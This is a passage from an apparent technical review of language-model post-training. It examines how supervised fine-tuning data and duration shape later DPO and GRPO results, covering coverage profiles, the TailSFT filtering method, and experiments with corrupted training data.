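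Some studies of training budgets can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used the preferred answer from each pair for SFT, then the whole pair for DPO. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human comparisons of summaries, its win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% with 230 pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover. They suggest that the small dataset damaged an ability the base model already had. The experiment doesn't show whether SFT or DPO caused the drop.

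### Evidence that preference training inherits the limits of SFT

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of different SFT data in *Fixing It in Post*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either the Tülu 3 data or SmolTalk, which has about 1.1 million examples, and then ran DPO on each model with the same data. They also tried TuluTalk, a smaller mixture they assembled from highly rated examples in both datasets.

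Averaged across 14 benchmarks, the model trained on SmolTalk scored 51.38 after SFT and 52.96 after DPO, while the model trained on the Tülu data scored 50.32 and 51.89. DPO improved both models by about 1.6 points, so the gap between them barely changed. The model trained on TuluTalk, which is 27% smaller than SmolTalk, scored 53.08 after DPO, about the same as the SmolTalk model.

We would expect this if a model carries the advantages of its SFT data into later training. But the gap is only about one point, less than the spread of up to 2.4 points that Xia and colleagues found between random subsets, so a second run could change it. More importantly, neither dataset is weak. A model rated over 80% of the prompts in each as good or excellent, so we can learn little from the comparison about whether DPO can repair bad data.

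The datasets also differ in several ways. In the Tülu data, 95% of the examples have a single exchange and 36% concern mathematics. In SmolTalk, 70% have several exchanges, and about 30% involve editing, creative writing, brainstorming or advice. The experiment can't show which difference mattered, and the benchmarks would probably miss much of the benefit of conversational data.

Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, varied the length of SFT instead of the data. They trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. To get credit, the model had to identify the flaw in one version of the code and recognise that it was gone from the repaired version. When SFT lasted five passes over the data instead of one, the score after DPO was 34.9% higher in relative terms. With ORPO, which combines an SFT loss and a preference loss, it was 14.5% higher.

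The DPO model in their final comparison scored 16.94%. If it started from the model with five passes of SFT, then DPO on the model with one pass must have scored about 12.6%, which is below the 14.95% that their SFT model reached without any preference training. DPO evidently did not make up for the missing passes of SFT.

The two gains may not measure the same thing. Li and colleagues sampled the DPO pairs from the SFT model, so a better SFT model may also have produced better pairs. ORPO's pairs normally come from a stronger teacher model, so its result would better isolate the effect of the starting point. But ORPO includes some SFT of its own, which could help a weak model catch up. The experiment covers one model and one narrow task, and it shows the effect of longer training, not of more diverse data.

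A model may solve almost the same problems before and after DPO, which is another sign of inheritance. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models for formal reasoning that a program can check. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8. At 27 billion parameters, DPO added just seven problems, but the share of answers verified as correct rose by 4.6 percentage points. Here DPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

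The security study was an exception to that pattern. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 34.6% for the SFT model and 40.3% for the DPO model. DPO had either made some very unlikely answers common enough to turn up in eight attempts or helped the model generalise to new ones. The starting model can limit preference training, but it doesn't completely determine which problems the final model will solve.

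SFT can also affect how much diversity preference training removes. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost much more diversity during DPO when more of it remained after SFT.

### What these experiments leave untested

These experiments varied the number of demonstrations, the length of training, or whole datasets that differ in many respects. None of them varied the diversity of SFT prompts or responses at a fixed size and quality and then applied the same preference training. It is therefore unknown whether the benefits of more varied responses, which *From Macro to Micro* measured after SFT, would survive DPO.

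Comparisons between separate projects can't fill the gap, because training details can matter more than the SFT data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying Olmo 3's preference data to a different SFT model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. At first, DPO lowered the model's scores. The developers traced this to a mechanism that balances work between the subnetworks. With the mechanism on, the top-ranked subnetwork differed from the SFT model's choice for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% with it off. After they turned it off, DPO made the answers more helpful without harming reasoning, although someone who saw only the first result might have blamed the SFT data.

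Researchers can hold the preference stage fixed in two ways. They can give every SFT model the same preference pairs, which isolates the effect of the model's starting probabilities. Or they can use the same procedure to sample new pairs from each model, which also includes the model's effect on what labellers see and is closer to how developers used RLHF for InstructGPT. A good experiment would do both, and would include an online method because DPO is, in theory, more vulnerable than online methods to gaps in coverage.

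LIMA and the Alpaca model it beat would be a natural place to start, since neither went through preference training. Training both on the same few thousand preference pairs would show whether LIMA's advantage lasts.

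## Coverage before reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested the effect of SFT on later training more directly for tasks with checkable answers, because a program can count how often the SFT model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples a group of K responses to each prompt and gives each one a reward r, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. It then compares each reward with the group's average:

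$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and responses with a negative A less likely. If one response in four is correct, its A is positive and the other three have a negative A. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so A is zero for all of them, with a small constant in the denominator preventing division by zero. The prompt then has no effect on the model, apart from any penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

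If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all four attempts will fail in 96% of groups of four. If it solves the problem 20% of the time, all four will fail in 41% of groups. The initial policy therefore determines how many prompts the algorithm can learn from at first.

### Models that never succeed

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with a line from a film. They used SFT to train one copy of each of four models to produce the line more often and another to avoid it. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only responses containing the exact line.

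| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Trained on the line, before | Trained on the line, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The copies trained to avoid the line never produced it in 10,000 samples, before or after reinforcement learning. The unmodified Qwen3-8B didn't either, although it was the newest and largest kind of model tested. The outcome depended on how likely the line was at the start.

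Partial credit can help when a model rarely succeeds. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.2% with a reward only for the correct answer, and to 92.2% when another model also gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced before.

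The evidence is stronger for rare behaviour than for absent behaviour. A copy of the model trained to avoid the correct answer started at 0% and stayed there even when the reward gave partial credit, although it learned to complete more of the steps. Writing such a detailed reward also requires knowing the solution in advance.

Reinforcement learning can succeed even when a model fails every test problem beforehand. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Applying both in that order turns 41234 into 12344 and then 42344. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but their training had never mixed the two. None of them solved any of 150 mixed problems, even with 64 attempts per problem.

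After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, but Gemma-3-1B solved 47.6% on the first attempt. Qu found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Those few successes were apparently enough for learning to start and spread to other prompts.

A small amount of SFT helped the other two models. After 100 demonstrations of mixed problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 4.6% to 31.1%.

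### The coverage profile

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues define how well a model covers a range of good responses. Write π_D for the policy that generated the data, such as the people who wrote the demonstrations, and π for the trained model. The *coverage profile* at scale N is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

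The coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the data policy is at least N times less likely under the model than under the data policy. A lower value means better coverage.

Suppose cooks recommend three ways to cook an egg, and two models have learned from them:

| | Cooks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Microwave | 25% | 29.9% | 40% |
| Oven | 5% | 0.1% | 30% |
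| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the cooks | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Coverage profile at N = 10 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Chance that 16 samples include the oven | 56% | 1.6% | 99.7% |

Model A has the lower divergence, and therefore the lower cross-entropy, because it closely matches the two common answers. But it gives the oven answer only a fiftieth of the probability that the cooks do. If only the oven answer earned a reward, reinforcement learning would work far better if it started from model B.

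The divergence is the average log ratio between the two policies, while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio is large. A model can lower the divergence by fitting common responses more closely, even as it becomes less likely to produce a rare one. Chen and colleagues observed this in experiments with small graphs, where the divergence kept falling during training but coverage sometimes got worse.

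A model can also have good coverage despite a high divergence. If one cook in 200 recommends the microwave and the model never does, the divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training can achieve good coverage with less data than it needs for a low divergence, so cross-entropy training isn't inherently bad for coverage.

The coverage profile also gives an upper bound on how many samples a model needs. If Cov_N is at most one half, then 2N log(1/ε) samples are enough for the best one to come within Cov_N + ε of the data policy's success rate. For model A, with N = 10 and ε = 0.05, 60 samples are enough to come within ten percentage points.

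Researchers rarely know the data policy's probabilities, so they can't calculate the coverage profile for real data. They use pass@K instead, with K near the number of responses that reinforcement learning samples per prompt. The two measures are related only if the data policy gives correct responses reasonably often, because a model that perfectly covers wrong answers will still have a poor pass@K.

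### TailSFT

To limit how much probability SFT takes from valid alternatives, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, propose skipping the examples on which the model has improved the most:

1. Before training, record the initial policy's loss on every example, averaged over its tokens.
2. At each training step, draw a batch and calculate the model's current loss on each example.
3. Find the examples whose loss has fallen the most since the start, and leave out a chosen fraction of the batch.
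4. Update the model on the remaining examples with the ordinary SFT loss.

Suppose a batch has four examples with initial losses of 2.0, 1.0, 3.0 and 0.5, and current losses of 0.8, 0.7, 2.5 and 0.4. If the method leaves out a quarter of the batch, it skips the example whose loss fell the most, from 2.0 to 0.8. A filter based on current loss alone would skip the example at 0.4, which was easy from the start and has barely changed. An example skipped at one step can return later.

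Malladi and colleagues prove that comparing each response with the initial policy can give coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or a fixed probability threshold. Their proof assumes the best possible threshold, which a developer wouldn't know, and a simplified setting in which the ideal policy removes the initial policy's wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions. The guarantee is also weaker than it may appear, because the initial policy can have perfect coverage in this setting without any training. If correct responses make up 20% of the initial policy, the ideal policy makes each of them five times as likely, so the initial policy has perfect coverage at any N above 5. The method can match that by skipping every example, which leaves the initial policy unchanged.

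The first filtering experiment used a graph-navigation task. Each prompt describes a graph with exactly eight valid paths from a starting point to a target. During pretraining, a small model sees a random valid path for each graph, so an ideal pretrained model would give each path a probability of one eighth. The SFT data uses only one of these paths for each graph, chosen by a hidden rule, and only that path counts as correct.

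Ordinary SFT gave the lowest cross-entropy and the highest pass@1, but TailSFT and two simpler filters had substantially higher pass@8. Malladi and colleagues explain that ordinary SFT fits most examples too closely and loses paths that a minority of examples require. TailSFT did slightly worse than the simpler filters because all eight paths should start out equally likely, which makes the initial loss uninformative. The comparison somewhat favours filtering, since each filter's result comes from the setting with the highest pass@8.

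### TailSFT on Olmo 3

Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on one mathematics dataset and three coding datasets. TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than ordinary SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test. The largest gain was 16.8 points, from 24.2% to 41.0%, on a test of predicting a program's output. The largest gain in mathematics was 3.1 points. Changes in pass@1 were mixed.

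For five of these combinations, they ran GRPO from both versions, with four responses per prompt. The mathematics models were trained on OpenMathInstruct-2 (OMI), and the others on the coding datasets BigCode, Magicoder and OpenCodeInstruct (OCI). MBPP+ is a set of short Python problems.

| SFT data and test | pass@16 before, SFT | pass@16 before, TailSFT | pass@1 before, SFT | pass@1 before, TailSFT | pass@1 after, SFT | pass@1 after, TailSFT |
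|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMI, hardest MATH-500 problems | 66.4% | 69.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| OMI, AIME | 15.2% | 18.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 74.7% | 78.8% | 53.0% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 75.3% | 78.7% | 55.4% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| OCI, MBPP+ | 81.2% | 82.4% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

In all three coding comparisons, the TailSFT model was less accurate before reinforcement learning but more accurate afterwards, so choosing the SFT model with the higher pass@1 would have led to the worse final model each time.

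For BigCode and Magicoder, however, the ordinary SFT and TailSFT models differed in learning rate as well as filtering. Ordinary SFT used 3 × 10⁻⁵ and TailSFT used 2 × 10⁻⁵. When both used the lower rate, TailSFT's advantage in pass@16 on MBPP+ fell from 4.1 points to 2.1 for BigCode and barely changed for Magicoder, from 3.4 to 3.5. The 16.8-point gain also comes from BigCode, so the learning rates probably differed in that comparison too.

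A lower learning rate alone could give better coverage than TailSFT. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, ordinary SFT reached a pass@16 of 79.5% with BigCode and 80.7% with Magicoder. Its pass@1 scores, 47.5% and 53.1%, were lower than TailSFT's, so the lower learning rate also traded accuracy on one attempt for coverage. Running GRPO from these models would show whether filtering is worth the added complexity.

The mathematics and OCI comparisons are more convincing because they used equal learning rates. TailSFT led by 1.2 to 2.6 points after reinforcement learning there, and the reversal in pass@1 still appeared with OCI. The standard deviations come from sampling answers three times, not from repeating the training, so it is unclear how much these gains would vary between training runs.

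Some of TailSFT's benefit comes from doing less damage than ordinary SFT. On AIME, the base model had a pass@16 of 20.9%, compared with 18.3% after TailSFT and 15.2% after ordinary SFT. Malladi and colleagues suggest checking for such damage on problems that the base model sometimes solves. They estimate each problem's pass@16 from its pass@1, then divide the total loss during ordinary SFT by the total gain. The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 cases. In ten of those 11, TailSFT improved pass@16 on the problems that the base model sometimes solves, and in the other it left pass@16 essentially unchanged. Some cases with a lower ratio improved too.

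### When SFT scores mislead

TailSFT changes the SFT method, but the choice of data and the length of training can create the same conflict between early and final scores. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Repeating the data often improved SFT scores without improving the final model after reinforcement learning. Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct kept improving for up to four passes over its SFT data, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped rising beyond two passes. For Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly increased accuracy at first, but further SFT made the final model worse. In most experiments, though, two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

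Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on randomly chosen ones, but led to significantly lower scores after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already generates, but that they prepare it less well for harder reasoning.

They then checked which measurements of an SFT model best predicted the ranking of the final models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

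| What varied | Model | SFT pass@1 | SFT pass@64 | Loss on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Selection of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Selection of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

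SFT accuracy correlates substantially with final accuracy, at about 0.7, but it can't reliably identify the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In one group of Llama models, it explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. Pass@64 was a better predictor, as we would expect if reinforcement learning mainly turns occasional successes into reliable ones.

Ouyang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both favoured well-rated answers over a low held-out loss. But Kang and colleagues found that a rising held-out loss went with smaller gains from reinforcement learning, so the checkpoint that gives the best answers now may be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics.

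These are correlations, so they don't prove that raising pass@64 would improve the final model. TailSFT provides some evidence that it would, because it changed the SFT model and then compared the results after the same GRPO procedure.

### Eight wrong sums

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* appears to contradict this, because none of its measures of SFT accuracy predicted the final result. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K school mathematics solutions after inserting errors such as a wrong operation or a missing step. They made 361 versions of the dataset by varying the type and position of the error, whether the reasoning or the final answer was wrong, and the share of faulty examples. They then applied GRPO using the original problems with correct answers.

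As the share of faulty examples rose to 100%, average SFT accuracy (measured as pass@2, like all the main results) fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of the share of faulty examples, and the worst version was only 1.8 points below the model trained on correct solutions. The correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning was close to zero and not statistically significant for any number of attempts from 1 to 32.

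That lack of correlation is less surprising given how little the final scores varied. If nearly every model ends up at 60%, there is little difference for any measurement of the SFT models to predict. The models evidently all found enough correct answers for GRPO to learn from, and the researchers kept training until performance stopped improving. Pass@K should predict final scores better when correct answers are rare or training is short.

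In another experiment, the SFT examples taught only the form of an answer. Each consisted of a question, one line of working and a final number, with the required markers between them. In the corrupted version, the numbers were random, as in "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26". GRPO reached 69.3% after SFT on eight corrupted examples, compared with 60.7% after SFT on correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% without SFT.

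The low score without SFT probably reflects format as much as ability. The evaluation accepted an answer only if it followed the exact pattern, and the model trained without SFT formatted its solutions badly. Given 32 attempts, it still solved 80.1% of the problems. If the reward used the same strict rule, a correct answer in the wrong format would have received no reward, so teaching the format would have given the model many more rewarded answers to learn from during reinforcement learning.

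It is less clear why eight wrong sums were better than thousands of correct solutions. The researchers suggest that longer training on GSM8K solutions restricted the model's later exploration, which fits the findings of Kang and colleagues. With a batch size of four and four passes, eight examples give eight updates, while the full dataset gives almost 7,000. Stopping SFT on correct solutions after eight updates would show whether the amount of training explains the difference. The exact score from eight examples is also uncertain, since eight *correct* sums led to only 60.9%. Most other sets of simple sums still did better than full solutions.

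### What this means for data quality

The corrupted examples did little lasting harm because the base model could already solve some of the problems and the reward identified its correct answers. Neither condition always holds. Qu's models could follow the format and perform both operations but never combined them successfully, and two of the three needed demonstrations of complete solutions before reinforcement learning could help. Well-formatted but wrong solutions would presumably not have been enough for those two.

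The right SFT data depends on what the model lacks. To find out, a developer can sample many answers from the model before reinforcement learning and read the failures. If the answers are correct but badly formatted, a few examples may be enough. If the model never solves a certain kind of problem, it needs demonstrations of how to solve it. If it already solves most problems within several attempts, more SFT may only make its answers less varied, as Karouzos and colleagues found with Olmo 3.

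Correctness still matters if no reinforcement learning follows, as the fall from 43.6% to 13.8% shows, and for anything the reward doesn't cover. A program that compares final answers can't correct a false historical claim or an unsafe reply that the model learned in SFT. The corrupted-data experiments measured only GSM8K accuracy, so they don't show whether the bad examples caused harm elsewhere.

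### What may not carry over to preference training

The argument about groups in which every response fails applies to rewards of 0 or 1. In preference training, one bad answer is usually a little better than another, so a labeller or reward model can still provide a signal. A model could then improve in small steps towards answers it rarely gave at first, much as partial credit helped with the AIME problem. Good initial coverage should still speed up training, but poor coverage is less likely to stop it completely.

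DPO differs further because its fixed pairs can include an excellent answer that the SFT model would never produce. The SFT model's probabilities still affect the result, but pass@K doesn't measure that effect. Kang and colleagues did not test DPO, so their correlations are not evidence about it.

Pass@K is also hard to define for open-ended requests. A developer could count how often the best of 16 answers exceeds some score from a reward model, but the reward model may overrate the top-scoring answer. Broader coverage can make this problem worse, because more varied answers can include more that the reward model overrates.

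For the same reason, reinforcement learning probably won't correct faulty SFT data as well in instruction following. GRPO repaired the models trained on corrupted mathematics because a wrong answer earned no reward. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, crowd workers often liked confident answers that contained false claims. A reward learned from such judgements could reinforce errors from SFT instead of removing them.

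Clay and colleagues tested an extreme case of a bad reward by training Olmo 3 models with random scores on 10,000 varied prompts. After about 400 steps, the SFT model's answers became much more random and its scores in mathematics, knowledge and instruction following collapsed. The base model's answers became random sooner, while the DPO model's stayed stable for longer. They attribute this to the models from later training stages being less random at the start. A narrower initial policy may therefore be safer when the reward is unreliable, even though it produces fewer successes to reinforce when the reward is accurate.
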